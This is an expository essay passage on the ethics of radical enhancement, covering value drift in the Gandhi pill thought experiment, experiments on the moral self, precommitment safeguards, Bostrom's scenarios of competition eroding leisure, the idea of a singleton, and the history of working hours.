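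Williams and Parfit would find it harder to agree about Gandhi. The pills change only one trait, so the murderer he becomes can still remember Gandhi's childhood, speak his languages and laugh at his jokes. If we only count connections, the two men are strongly connected. But Gandhi lived for peace, so on Williams's account he has every reason not to want this future. Williams seems right. Parfit can reach the same conclusion if he gives some connections much more weight than others, and experiments suggest that most people do.

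### Which changes people see as a loss of self

In 1848 an iron rod went through the skull of Phineas Gage, a responsible and mild-mannered railway worker. He survived but became impulsive and foul-tempered, and people who knew him said he was "no longer Gage". Strohminger and Nichols (2014), in *The essential moral self*, wanted to know which mental changes lead people to say such things. They ran five online studies with American participants, who judged imaginary cases:

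| Participants | Case | Moral traits | Next highest category |
|---|---|---|---|
| 148 | Brain surgery removes one mental capacity | 4.8 out of 7 for no longer being the same man | 3.7 for memories and for desires |
| 209 | A pill removes one trait | 61% change in the person | 52% for personality |
| 318 | A soul moves into a new body | 4.7 out of 7 for the trait moving too | 4.2 for memories |
| 118 | Someone is reincarnated with their true self intact | Chosen as surviving in 58.5–89% of trials | 5.9–46.6% for personality |
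| 79 | An old friend has changed over 40 years | 62% effect on his true self | 45% for personality |

Moral traits ranked first every time, ahead of the memories that philosophers have usually emphasised. In the first study, each participant read about one kind of loss. Higher scores meant the man seemed more like a different person, and 4 was neutral. A man who could no longer recognise objects scored 2.7, hardly more than the 2.3 for a man whose mind hadn't changed. Losing all his memories raised the score to 3.7, and losing his conscience raised it to 4.8, so on average people only leaned towards saying that a man without a conscience was someone else.

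When participants imagined meeting the old friend, they thought that learning French changed his true self by 32 per cent, becoming better at planning by 39 per cent, and becoming cruel by 71 per cent. This supports Bostrom's view that a person could gain new abilities and remain herself, provided the upgrades didn't change her moral character.

Feldman and Wong (2025), in *Essential moral self remains unchallenged*, report a successful replication that also compared morality with ideology and religion. FORRT's *The essential moral self*, an entry in an atlas of replications, lists no others. *Personal identity, possible worlds, and medical ethics* describes a follow-up survey by Strohminger and Nichols of relatives of people with dementia, Alzheimer's disease and amyotrophic lateral sclerosis, a disease of the nerves that control movement. Most of the relatives were spouses or partners,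 according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Who Are You?*, and one question was whether the patient seemed like a stranger. Pacific Standard's *Identity Is Lost Without A Moral Compass* reports that traits such as kindness and loyalty again mattered most.

Other researchers doubt that morality has a special role in identity. In most of the 2014 studies, participants rated dozens of traits side by side, which may have made them rank the traits by importance. *The Aesthetic Self* reports experiments in which each person considered a single change, after saying how important that part of life was to them. In these experiments, changes in taste in music and art affected judgments of identity about as much as moral changes did. Taylor, Kalbach and Rose wrote stories about people who lost or kept their purpose in life, including a hacker of bad character. They concluded from three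 studies that purpose, not morality, directly affects judgments of identity. Gandhi's case doesn't help us choose between these explanations, because his pacifism was both his morality and his purpose.

### Whether the change is for better or worse

Gage's friends may have reacted to the direction of the change as well as its size. Tobia (2015) tested this with two stories about a fictional Phineas. In one, which Knobe quotes in *Personal Identity and Dual Character Concepts*, Phineas is extremely kind before the accident and very different afterwards. In the other, the accident improves him. Participants then read about a disagreement between Art, who thought Phineas had changed in some respects but was still the same person, and Bart, who thought he was not. Participants marked their own view on a scale from 1 (Art) to 7 (Bart).

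According to the summary in *One—But Not the Same*, people were more inclined to say that someone had remained the same person if his moral character had improved than if it had got worse. But *Investigating the Moral Self* reports that moral change in either direction disrupts identity more than memory loss does, so direction isn't the whole explanation. In the symposium on Tobia's later work, William Hirstein suggests that the real Gage had lost rational capacities, such as impulse control. If so, people may have been reacting to the loss of control rather than the loss of kindness.

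In *Revisiting the link between true-self and morality*, Lee and Feldman (2025) repeated earlier experiments on a closely related question with 803 Americans. Participants again thought that a change for the better reflected a person's true self more than a change for the worse. The effect was smaller than in the original study, accounting for about 20 per cent of the variance on one measure, down from 39 per cent. PCI Registered Reports, which reviewed the study, notes that people's judgments about the true self were also associated with social norms.

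### Why these judgments can't settle what matters

People tend to think they will survive an upgrade if they expect it to make them better, so they are poor judges of their own upgrades. After a hundred pills, Gandhi might consider pacifism a childish weakness and feel that he had become his true self. An abolitionist would use the same reasoning to say that the former slaveholder had become his true self. We agree with the abolitionist because we think slavery is wrong, not because we know something about identity that Gandhi doesn't.

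It also isn't always clear what participants meant. "He's still Jim" may mean that he is numerically the same man or that he has kept his character, and a percentage scale for how much someone has changed seems to measure the second. Tobia introduced Art and Bart to make the first meaning clearer. Most of the cases were also about other people. Strohminger and Nichols suggest that losing all one's memories may matter more to oneself than to one's friends, who can still enjoy one's company. *Identity Is Essentially Moral* (Strohminger, 2018) argues that we judge identity mainly to keep track of moral agents. Someone choosing a business partner has good reason to ask whether he is still honest, but that concern differs from the one she has for her own future.

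Knowing for certain whether Gandhi survived the pills wouldn't settle whether he should take them. If the murderer is someone else, Gandhi has given up his life to create a killer. If the murderer is still Gandhi, then he himself will kill people, which he might well think is worse. His values give him reason to refuse in either case. The experiments can show which losses people are likely to mind, but not whether they should mind them.

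### Commitments fixed in advance

People who don't expect to change much may see no need to protect themselves from change. In "The End of History Illusion", Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. Some reported how much they had changed in the past ten years, and others predicted how much they would change in the next ten. At every age, people reported more change than those ten years younger predicted.

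The study may overstate the mistake, because it compares predictions with memories, and people may exaggerate how different they used to be. Predicting no change can also be reasonable. A woman who will almost surely become either more outgoing or less, but has no idea which, may sensibly predict that she will stay the same. The study is therefore stronger evidence that people don't foresee how they will change than that they think they have stopped changing. That is still a problem for anyone who approves an upgrade because she expects to remain much the same.

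Alexander thinks Gandhi's best plan is to take five pills and prevent himself from taking a sixth. Gandhi could swear an oath, or give his most valuable possessions to a friend who would destroy them if he took another pill. Alexander calls such a limit a Schelling fence. It relies on a Schelling point, an arbitrary line that people treat as special, named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The game player does better to choose midnight than ten past, because nothing distinguishes ten past from twenty past. If he treats midnight as the only line he is likely to keep, he can see himself as choosing between stopping then and playing all night.

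The penalty works only if the later Gandhi still values his possessions more than another million dollars. He will also want to move the fence to 90 per cent, and will have the same arguments for 90 that he had for 95. An arrangement he can't undo is therefore safer than a promise to himself.

But an arrangement that a person can't undo also stops him from acting on anything he learns later. Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who plans to give the land he will inherit to the peasants. Fearing that his socialist ideals will fade, he signs a document giving the land away, which only his wife can revoke, and makes her promise never to do so, even if he later begs her. In middle age, he begs her. Many readers feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man. In LSE's *Gauging Personal Identity*, Tobia points out that the nobleman changes for the worse, which may be why his older self seems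 like someone else. Tobia also wrote a version in which the young man starts with anti-socialist ideals. If the wife had promised a selfish young man that she would stop his generous older self from giving the land away, she would have a much weaker reason to keep her word.

### A copy with the power to reverse a change

Bostrom suggests a more flexible safeguard, which he calls a safety pact. Before altering her mind, a person authorizes people she trusts to reverse the alteration if they believe her earlier self wouldn't have approved of the result. An emulation could appoint a copy of itself and give it a certain period to undo the changes. He mentions the idea only briefly, as something worth exploring.

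An unaltered copy of Gandhi, made before the first pill, would solve his problem with the sixth, because the copy would still have all of his pacifism and would compare each later version with the original. If Gandhi instead made a new copy before each pill and deleted the old one, each copy would have lost nearly as much pacifism as the man it was judging, and he would continue to lose his pacifism gradually.

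The copy must also stay as it was, but if it runs for two hundred years, it will have its own experiences and may change too. Its owner could pause it and wake it only to give a verdict, but it would then know nothing about the current world. It might also be a bad judge of new abilities. Suppose a woman who never cared for music alters her hearing and now spends most of her time composing. Her copy may hear her music as noise and see only that she has given up her old friends for it.

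Reversing a change could also do harm. If the composer has lived with her new hearing for thirty years, she has work and friendships that depend on it. Losing them against her will might be as bad for her as the original change would have been for someone who never wanted it. This is a reason to keep the reversal period short, but a short period offers little protection against changes that build up slowly. The copy seems most useful for mistakes a person could recognise within weeks, such as an upgrade that left her indifferent to her children.

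### When the standard changes too

In *Destiny and Desire* (2021), the philosopher Russell Blackford argues that radical enhancement would change the standards by which people later judged the decision to enhance. He draws on the philosopher L. A. Paul, who calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what she could learn only by having it and also changes how she evaluates it. Someone considering such an experience must choose whether to go by her present preferences or the ones she would have afterwards.

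Blackford suggests that we can only act on our present desires and values, but points out that these include some openness to change. People become parents, soldiers and doctors knowing that they will come to care about different things. He adds that our ancestors might have prevented changes in values that we now welcome, such as the loss of many sexual taboos, if they had been able to foresee them.

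Blackford also sees an important difference between these cases and radical enhancement. A medical student has met doctors and has some idea of what she will become. The philosopher Agnes Callard calls this aspiration, and contrasts it with the adventure of a young American who sets off for Europe to "find herself". Nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement, so there is no one to ask what it is like. Blackford concludes that it would be a high-risk adventure.

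Openness to change is a good reply to anyone who wants to keep every present value, but most people are open only to some kinds of change. Gandhi might be glad to learn that he was wrong about diet or religion, and still not want a pill that gave him a taste for killing. One useful test is whether the later self could give reasons that the earlier self would recognise. The former slaveholder could appeal to the golden rule, which he had always claimed to follow, even though pills changed him. Gandhi the murderer could tell his earlier self only that killing no longer bothered him. But the test may fail when people most need it, because a much more intelligent later self might have excellent reasons that the earlier self couldn't follow.

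Blackford recommends reaching radical enhancement through moderate enhancement, with pauses to take stock before going further. Small steps let people learn from each change, and they may be able to reverse it. But Gandhi could have paused before every pill and still become a murderer, if each time he compared himself only with who he was the day before. A pause is much more useful if people also look back to where they began. A society can't keep a copy of its founders, but it can at least use their letters, laws and novels to ask what they would have objected to and whether it has a good answer.

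All these safeguards work only if people can refuse the next upgrade. Gandhi gives up only a million dollars by stopping at five pills, but a worker who stops at her fifth upgrade while her rivals go on to a sixth may lose her livelihood.

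## Would competition remove rest and enjoyment?

If workers who stopped upgrading themselves kept losing their places to rivals who continued, the only people left might eventually be those who had given up everything that didn't help them compete, including whatever they had once hoped to enjoy. Bostrom explores this possibility in *The Future of Human Evolution*. He thinks we have no strong reason to expect either this outcome or its opposite, so we shouldn't be confident that evolution will take us somewhere good.

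### Two bleak scenarios

In Bostrom's first scenario, engineers have learned to emulate minds and to separate an emulation into parts, such as those that do arithmetic and find words. Parts that follow a common standard work better together, so competition favours them. An emulation can rent an arithmetic module that is better than her own to do her accounts. Later she hires a language module to put her thoughts into words, and finally an executive module to examine her goals and make her decisions. Some emulations would rather do these things themselves. Bostrom compares them to people who knit their own cardigans, and expects more efficient emulations to outcompete them over time.

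Eventually there may be no whole minds left, only productive networks of modules. We don't usually think a company has feelings apart from those of its staff. A network of modules might be like a company with no staff, in which case nobody would benefit from its wealth.

The scenario assumes that separate modules would outperform whole minds and that networks of these modules wouldn't be conscious. Both assumptions are uncertain. Bostrom accepts that a language module might have to fit the arithmetic module so closely that the most efficient unit would be about the size of a human mind. But he suggests that human minds may be the best design only for brains made of neurons, which can't copy their parts or send much information from one skull to another. Nobody knows how to establish that the networks wouldn't be conscious. Bostrom's argument requires only that we can't rule out either assumption.

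In the second scenario the workers remain conscious but have time only for work. People value humour, love, games, art, dancing, friendship and sport for their own sake. We enjoy these things because enjoying them helped our ancestors to survive and reproduce, but it may not help our descendants. The most successful workers might spend every hour on dull, repetitive tasks aimed at "improving the eighth decimal of some economic output measure". Their lives might still be worth living, but Bostrom thinks their world would have lost most of what gives life value.

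### Why our preferences may not last

A man who wanted as many children as possible would donate to sperm banks as often as he could. Hardly anyone does this, because evolution gave people a desire for sex and a fondness for children, which were enough to produce large families before contraception. Bostrom calls this an evolutionary disequilibrium, meaning our preferences are no longer the ones that would spread best today. If technology stopped changing, he expects that people would gradually come to want children for their own sake or to dislike birth control. Customs might change faster than genes, since groups that encourage large families would grow.

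This disequilibrium, Hanson's "dream time", is one reason present incomes are far above what people need to survive. The other is that human beings reproduce slowly. A couple can have about one child a year, and each child takes some fifteen years to grow up. An emulation could copy itself almost at once, and the copy would already be an adult with all the original's skills. Bostrom thinks such a population might double in days. If it doubled every week, a single emulation would become more than eight billion after 33 weeks.

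No economy could grow that fast for long. Even if people spread into space in every direction at the speed of light, the volume they had reached would grow only eightfold whenever their travel time doubled. A government that promised every emulation a minimum income and let them copy themselves freely would soon go bankrupt. Emulations need computers to run on, so in practice their population would grow until the average emulation earned little more than the cost of its hardware.

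Poverty alone wouldn't end rest, since poor people have always had songs and holidays. Rest would disappear only if it reduced the number of copies someone could afford. Suppose two emulations earn the same hourly wage, but one works twenty hours a day while the other works sixteen and plays the violin for four. The first has more money left over to pay for copies, and her copies share her habits. Selection could start with only a few people like her. Bostrom thinks it is safe to assume that some people alive today would make many copies of themselves and give up leisure if they could.

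### Whether play would survive as a signal

Much of what people do for fun may have evolved as display. A peacock's enormous tail is a burden that only a healthy bird can carry, so peahens benefit from preferring it. Telling jokes may similarly show that someone has a quick mind, and dancing may show that they have a fit body. If future beings also needed to advertise their qualities, they might keep jokes and dancing even though these produced nothing.

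Bostrom gives three reasons to doubt that competition would preserve worthwhile displays such as music. First, many displays in nature serve to attract mates, and emulations wouldn't need mates to reproduce. Second, there may be easier ways to prove what one can do. A bank checks a borrower's accounts rather than judging her wealth by her watch, and an auditor might one day inspect a mind directly and certify its abilities. Third, a display can use up resources without being worthwhile. The Kwakiutl chiefs of the American Northwest competed by destroying their own wealth in public, and future displays could be more like that than like music.

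These are good reasons not to rely on signalling, but play might survive in other ways. *Moloch*, a short essay from a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, distinguishes competitions that can be won by excelling on one measure from those that require at least some success on every measure. A candidate for office, for example, may need some substance as well as a good appearance. If inventive work requires a playful mind, the most productive workers will be playful, and competition will favour them. But competition would then protect only as much play as is useful, and only until someone found a way to be inventive without it.

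### Two senses of being outcompeted

Bostrom uses the term "eudaemonic agents" for conscious beings who spend some of their resources on things worthwhile in themselves. He points out that rivals could outcompete them in two senses. They might lose what they own and die out, or they might survive, perhaps without falling in number, while their share of the world's population and wealth kept shrinking.

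A simple model illustrates the second sense. Suppose one type of agent reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a period, while a second type spends some of its income on enjoyment and grows by 8 per cent. The first type starts with 1 per cent of all wealth. The ratio of its wealth to the second type's grows by a factor of 1.10/1.08, or about 1.0185, each period. To hold half the total, the first type has to raise this ratio from 1:99 to 1:1, which takes ln 99 ÷ ln 1.0185, or about 250 periods. Reaching 99 per cent takes about another 250.

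| Periods | Share of those who reinvest everything | Wealth of the others, as a multiple of what they started with |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1 |
| 100 | 6% | 2,200 |
| 250 | 50% | 227 million |
| 400 | 94% | 23 trillion |
| 500 | 99% | 5 × 10^16 |

The second type gets richer every period. After 250 periods it has lost half its share of the total, but it has 227 million times as much wealth as it started with. If these agents care only about how much they can enjoy, they are no worse off so far. A smaller difference in growth would also make the change much slower. If the second type grew by 9.9 per cent per period, the first type would need about 5,050 periods to reach half the total.

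This can continue only while there are more resources to use. Suppose they run out when total wealth has grown a billionfold, which in the original model happens in period 260. The first type then holds about 54 per cent of the wealth and the second 46. From then on, each can grow only by taking from the other. If property is secure, the agents who enjoy themselves can live on what they have indefinitely. If it isn't, they face rivals who have spent nothing on enjoyment and may have spent a great deal on weapons.

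Bostrom doubts that eudaemonic agents could protect their property forever. He thinks the outcome would be a disaster even if they could, because non-eudaemonic agents would have used up matter and energy that might have supported worthwhile lives. It would be a disaster compared with what was possible, but it could still include more happiness than the world has ever contained. The model also makes the non-eudaemonic agents' victory look more certain than it is. It assumes that the gap in growth never closes, that children and copies always behave like their parents, and that nobody intervenes.

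### The trap in general

*Meditations on Moloch* (Alexander, 2014) extends this reasoning to many kinds of rivalry. In a passage that *Notes From Moloch* quotes, competitors for one thing find that they can get more of it if they "throw some other value under the bus". Those who do so prosper, and the rest must copy them or lose. Once they have all done it, nobody is ahead and the value is gone. In one of Alexander's examples, families compete for the nicest houses. A family that takes a second job can outbid its neighbours, but when every family has two jobs, they all live in much the same houses as before and have less free time.

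Alexander calls this a multipolar trap, and he thinks a few things have kept it from destroying everything we value. People sometimes have more resources than they need, so they can compete less hard. Bodies have limits, so a factory owner can't work his staff around the clock. People can also agree to hold back. He fears that technology will weaken all of these restraints. A drug that replaced sleep, for example, would remove one of the oldest limits on the working day.

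Critics answer that real rivals are rarely so helpless. Firms merge when competition is ruining them, many people choose an easier job for less money, and an employer who demands too much may run out of applicants. This is a fair description of work today, but it depends on workers being hard to copy. An employer of emulations could search for one person willing to work every waking hour, then fill the office with copies of him.

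Competition has probably imposed a worse way of life on people before. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi describes how farmers displaced hunters and gatherers almost everywhere, though early farmers were more malnourished and had more diseases. Farming fed more people from the same land, so farmers usually won when the two groups fought over territory. Hardly anyone would have chosen the change in advance, and nobody could have chosen it for the world. Assadi calls a future that arises this way an evolutionary future. The example shows that a harder life can spread because it supports more people, but it doesn't show that competition removes enjoyment altogether, since farmers still danced, told stories and fell in love.

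Assadi also explains why recent history may make competition look weaker than it is. Many countries restrict nuclear power more strictly than fossil fuels, even though nuclear power is generally safer, and they haven't disappeared as a result. One reason may be that technology has changed too quickly for selection to catch up. By the time an institution suited to one set of machines has spread, the machines are different. If technology stopped changing, selection could keep favouring the same practices for thousands of years.

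The 2025 paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, describes how people could lose out even if no one copies a mind. States and companies have looked after people partly because they needed workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. If AI systems take over most of these roles, states and companies will have less reason to serve human interests, even if no AI system ever tries to seize power. People might have all the leisure they want, at least at first, but less and less say over whether they keep it.

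### Whether enjoyment can wait

The best reply to Bostrom is that people who want to enjoy themselves can wait until the competition is over, and reinvest everything until then to keep up with their most single-minded rivals. In the model above, an agent who reinvested everything for 250 periods would have about 98 times as much as if she had spent part of her income on enjoyment throughout. Assadi traces the argument to Carl Shulman, who made it in 2012, and Paul Christiano, who developed it in 2013.

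Shulman imagines two civilisations that begin to settle an empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with people leading rich and happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread. Both would send out probes that could build more probes from the material around each star. Every probe would need a vast store of information to navigate and build. An instruction to create happy lives after all the stars have been settled might enlarge that store by one part in a billion, which Shulman suggests would slow the probe by perhaps one part in a trillion. By the time the Locusts had travelled ten billion light years, the Eudaimonians would be a hundredth of a light year behind, far less than the difference ordinary accidents would make.

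Because the universe is expanding, only galaxies within a few billion light years are close enough to reach. The race would therefore end before that tiny difference gave the Locusts any noticeable advantage, although in an infinite universe it would eventually be decisive. As fewer stars remained to claim, there would also be less reason to burn resources for a little more speed, and the Eudaimonians could start to use theirs for something better.

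Christiano argues that any agent that can plan has reason to survive and gather resources, whatever it ultimately wants. Someone who hopes to fill a galaxy with happy people will compete just as hard for it as someone who hopes to fill it with copies of himself. Foxes can't plan for their great-grandchildren, so evolution could only give them drives, such as hunger, that usually led to more foxes. Christiano concludes that selection among agents that can plan would favour patience, so the people who most influence the world in a thousand years will tend to be those who care now about what happens then. He expects them to be more altruistic than people today.

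If this is right, joylessness is not an advantage in itself, and the argument from selection is much weaker. But selection for patience doesn't favour enjoyment either. A patient agent who wants paperclips would do as well as one who wants parties, so the outcome depends on what the most patient agents want at the start. Christiano's essay *Why might the future be good?*, which sets out his argument, gives two reasons for hope. People whose lives matter might bargain for what they want, or altruists might use their influence to make the world good. He relies more on the altruists, because self-interest alone could leave a population of minds that crave survival and feel no joy.

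Hanson is less hopeful about altruists who spend their resources too early. He argues in *On Evolved Values* (2021) that people who put less effort into reproduction than others do must accept that tendencies like theirs will become rarer. Someone who builds a useful bridge and has fewer descendants as a result helps people today, but she may reduce the number of future people who would build bridges. Shulman and Christiano could agree, and would presumably advise her to invest first and build the bridge later.

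### What the patient plan needs

The plan works only if the agents still want to enjoy themselves when the time comes. Suppose that patient agents keep pace with their rivals, but each period one in a thousand of those who still intend to enjoy themselves permanently gives up the idea. After 250 periods, 78 per cent of the agents still intend to enjoy themselves. After 5,000 periods, fewer than 1 per cent do. People who have worked without a break for centuries may stop wanting anything else, much as Gandhi gradually loses his pacifism in the thought experiment where he takes one pill after another.

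Software might be better than people at keeping a purpose. Engineers can catch nearly every error in an instruction by storing several copies and comparing them. Assadi adds that an AI system needn't age or die, and that its owners might be able to restore an earlier version if its goals changed. Bostrom accepts that advanced beings could prevent random copying errors, but is less sure they could prevent changes that come from learning, growth or combining parts of different minds. A probe that only has to store an instruction for a billion years has an easier task than a society that has to preserve the instruction's original meaning.

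They must also be able to keep what they have once they stop competing. Neighbours with warships could easily rob a civilisation that had used its last thousand stars to build concert halls. An attack across the distances between stars might require vast resources, and Assadi notes that in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will cut groups of galaxies off from one another completely. He compares this to the isolation of the Andaman Islanders, who could go on hunting and gathering because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Nobody knows whether future technology will favour defence to that extent.

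A person can put off leisure more easily than consciousness. If competition only requires long hours, a woman can work now and play the violin later. If it requires her to replace her mind with rented modules, there may be no conscious person left to enjoy the leisure. Any plan to postpone enjoyment would then have to include an instruction to create conscious minds again at the end, and something unconscious would have to carry it out.

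Even if everything goes well, the enjoyment comes very late. People alive during the race would have as little time for it as their joyless rivals, and most of them might die before the race ended. A very selfless person might accept this for the sake of later generations, but most people would want at least a few free evenings, and over enough time even those would reduce their share. The reply therefore shows that competition needn't make the distant future joyless, but it is much less comforting for anyone who has to live through the competition.

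### Taxes and subsidies

Bostrom considers two ways to protect eudaemonic agents while competition continues. One is to prevent any other type of agent from arising. He thinks this would fail because some people already have non-eudaemonic preferences, and others might acquire them by learning or altering their minds. A society could prevent that only by banning experimentation and change, which would make it a bad place to live.

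His preferred remedy is to change which types of mind succeed. Laws and customs already help determine who prospers, so a society could tax outsourcing and use the money to support whole, conscious minds that spend some of their time on worthwhile things. He doesn't want to eliminate all other types, because unconscious robots that owned property might make everyone richer. A tax would also let people keep using modules where they are most useful. *Moloch* likewise describes a good outcome in which people own the economy and unconscious modules do the work.

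Suppose each type in the model holds 100 units, and over the next period the first grows to 110 and the second to 108. If the government takes 1 unit from the first and gives it to the second, each has 109 and neither gains on the other. A modest tax can therefore cancel the effect of selection, provided that somebody can enforce it and tell the two types apart. Telling them apart may be difficult, because an employer who wanted the subsidy could order his workers to sing for an hour each evening, and an inspector would have to find out whether they enjoyed it.

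Bostrom gives several reasons why people who value enjoyment might not be able to preserve it just by paying for it themselves, without any subsidy. Their more productive rivals could rob them or persuade governments to pass laws against their interests. Some of their children might grow up with other preferences. And even if a million people all wanted conscious, playful beings to exist in the distant future, each might spend her money on something else, knowing that her own contribution would make almost no difference.

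### A single global authority

A country that adopted this tax on its own would face the same problem as the people it was trying to protect. If it grew by 9 per cent a period and a rival without the tax grew by 10, a rival that started with 1 per cent of their combined wealth would have half of it after about 500 periods. The country's leaders could foresee this and abolish the tax at once, so that rest disappeared long before anyone had outcompeted those who wanted it.

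Bostrom concludes that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. A singleton is a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, so it has no outside rivals. It could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship, a stable alliance of states, a superintelligent machine, or a moral code that people everywhere followed and enforced. He thinks its role could be limited to little more than preventing certain kinds of competition, and most people might hardly notice it. Before settling other stars, it would have to make sure that the settlers and all their descendants would want to keep its basic laws.

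A war could produce much the same result. Bostrom suggests that if war broke out, rival alliances might bargain for the support of agents who could bind themselves permanently to one side. Some eudaemonic agents might get good terms from the side that went on to win, and those terms would then guarantee their safety forever. But the war would be very destructive, and he would rather people reached the agreement without it.

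Assadi allows more ways to prevent an evolutionary future than Bostrom does. A world government could do it, but so might strong cooperation between independent powers, or a defensive advantage so great that people could safely ignore their rivals. To show how cooperation can fail, Alexander imagines a thousand fish farms on one lake. Each earns 1,000 dollars a month, but its pollution costs every farm a dollar a month, so they all end up with nothing. A filter costs 300 dollars a month. If every farmer uses one, each earns 700 dollars, but a farmer who disconnects his filter earns 999, and soon the others disconnect theirs too.

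Real fishers have done better than this. In the 1970s, according to Assadi, the fishers of Alanya in Turkey limited the number of licences and divided their waters into numbered places. Each drew lots for a starting place and moved along by one every day, so everyone had a turn at the best spots. They watched one another and needed no outside authority. This is encouraging, but the fishers could all see who was in the wrong place. If a star system secretly stopped resting, its neighbours might not notice until it was too strong to punish.

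Assadi suggests a way to estimate the risk. Anyone who thinks that an evolutionary future is certain without at least one of these three protections can multiply the chances that each will be missing:

P(evolutionary future) ≥ P(no world government) × P(no strong cooperation, given no world government) × P(no strong defensive advantage, given neither)

If someone puts each of these at a half, the chance of an evolutionary future is at least 12.5 per cent, assuming that humanity doesn't go extinct first. To get below 1 per cent, she would have to be very confident that at least one of the protections will exist, and Assadi argues that few people have good grounds for such confidence. But an evolutionary future is defined only as one that hardly anyone would have chosen, and it could still contain plenty of rest and enjoyment. The chance of a joyless future is therefore lower than the chance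 of an evolutionary one, though nobody knows by how much.

### The dangers of having no rivals

Bostrom himself warns that a singleton could make an oppressive regime both global and permanent. Assadi quotes the economist Bryan Caplan on why such a regime might be unusually stable. Its rulers would have no outside world to compare it with, so they would see no direct evidence that a better way of life was possible, and they could let science and the economy stagnate without falling behind anyone. They could stay in power by avoiding all change, which is easier than working out which changes are safe. A tyranny that didn't have to compete could also abolish rest and enjoyment out of cruelty or conviction, so removing competition wouldn't guarantee the protection Bostrom wants for them. Tomasik (2013), in *The Future of Darwinism*, similarly thinks that ending large-scale competition would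 probably not end suffering.

Hanson objects that a government without rivals would decay. According to Assadi, Hanson observes that organisms age, and that software, legal systems and firms also seem to rot as they get older. New firms usually replace old ones that have become slow and muddled, but nothing could replace a world government. The comparison is suggestive, but Hanson's examples all had competitors, and many decayed anyway and were mostly just replaced through competition. A world government might achieve something similar by letting its regions try different laws and adopting the ones that worked, but its rulers would have to be willing to give up power when their own methods failed.

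Decay would at least make tyranny less permanent, but selection could begin again as soon as the authority broke up. Assadi points out that even a world government that lasted a million years would cover only a small part of the time the earth can support life. An authority meant to control evolution would have to last far longer than any government in history, and a bad one that lasted that long would be a catastrophe.

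These dangers are a strong reason not to create a permanent authority before anyone knows whether it is needed. Assadi thinks that promoting cooperation between states may be more promising, and people can usually withdraw from an agreement that turns out badly. Waiting is also risky, because emulations could multiply faster than governments could negotiate. Bostrom leaves open which policies make sense now, even if only a singleton could control evolution in the end.

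## What working hours and status races show

Historical records mostly contradict the idea that competition steadily removes rest. Workers, firms and countries have competed for centuries, yet people in wealthy countries now work about half as many hours a year as they did in the late nineteenth century. But this leisure may depend on conditions, such as rising wages and human tiredness, that future technology could change.

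### Keynes's forecast

In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), Keynes predicted that living standards in progressive countries would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He thought people would have solved or nearly solved the economic problem by then if there were no major wars or population growth. He expected most people to still want some work, and suggested sharing out what remained in three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week.

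Keynes divided human needs into absolute needs, which people feel whatever their neighbours have, and relative needs, which people feel only if satisfying them would make them superior to others. A cold man wants a warm coat even if everyone else has one, whereas a man who wants the finest coat in town will want a better one as soon as a neighbour buys a finer coat than his. Keynes thought people could soon satisfy their absolute needs, but that relative needs might be insatiable because they rise with the general standard of living. In his forecast, he therefore assumed that most people wouldn't spend their growing wealth trying to outdo one another.

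Keynes also thought that people would need avarice for at least another hundred years, until everyone was rich enough to give it up. Shulman and Christiano's patient agents, who compete now to enjoy themselves later, would follow a similar plan. Keynes saw the danger that people would keep putting off the enjoyment. He describes a man for whom "jam is not jam unless it is a case of jam to-morrow", and retells a scene from Lewis Carroll's *Sylvie and Bruno* in which a tailor comes to collect two thousand pounds from the Professor. The Professor offers him four thousand if he will wait another year, and the tailor agrees, as he has for many years. The Professor is confident that the tailor will go on doubling the debt until he dies.

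### How far hours have fallen

Our World in Data's *Annual working hours per worker* (2025) uses estimates by the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns for the years before the Second World War. According to Our World in Data, their figures show that French workers' annual hours fell 54 per cent, from 3,168 in 1870 to 1,443 in 2000. Human Progress' *Working hours in wealthy countries declined by half over last 150 years* puts annual hours at 2,700 to 3,500 in the late nineteenth century and 1,300 to 1,800 recently. Spread over the whole year, the recent figures are about 25 to 35 hours a week.

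Keynes expected a fifteen-hour week, which without any holidays would be 780 hours a year. People in these countries still work roughly twice that. But his forecast was not far-fetched, because French hours fell by about 13 a year on average between 1870 and 2000, and at that rate they would reach 780 around 2050.

The decline hasn't been steady or the same everywhere. Huberman (2004), in *Working Hours of the World Unite?*, found that in 1870 Britain had the shortest working year of the countries he studied and Belgium the longest. By 1913 some continental countries had come close to British hours. Around 1900, Americans began to work longer hours than Europeans with similar incomes, according to Huberman and Minns (2005) in *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*. The economist John Pencavel found that the weekly hours of production workers in American manufacturing fell until the Second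 World War and showed little or no trend after 1950. According to Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost*, the decline in developed countries ended in the 1980s.

In the long series that Our World in Data uses, the figures up to 1938 are mainly for full-time production workers outside farming. From 1950, they cover all employees and the self-employed, including part-timers, so some of the apparent fall may come from the change in who was counted. But the estimates for 2000 differ by at most 200 hours between sources, far less than the fall in France. The figures also leave out housework, commuting and unpaid study, so shorter working hours don't always mean an equal gain in leisure.

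### Why hours fell and then slowed

One explanation for shorter working weeks is that workers chose more free time as their pay rose. The economist H. Gregg Lewis made this argument in 1957, reasoning that employers cared mainly about the total hours their staff worked and let each worker choose how many to do. In *The Productivity of Working Hours*, Pencavel (2014) tests this on American manufacturing between 1890 and 1930 and finds that weekly hours fell by about 0.27 per cent for every 1 per cent rise in real hourly pay.

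Pencavel then shows that a different explanation fits almost as well. Tired workers may produce so little at the end of a long week that employers stop wanting those hours once wages rise. Fitted to the years from 1890 to 1920, this account gives nearly the same figure of 0.27 per cent. The two explanations have different implications for the future. If workers chose shorter hours, they protected their leisure in a competitive economy, but if employers chose them, competition shortened the week, and only because people get tired. Pencavel thinks the most plausible account involves both sides, which makes it hard to tell how much each contributed.

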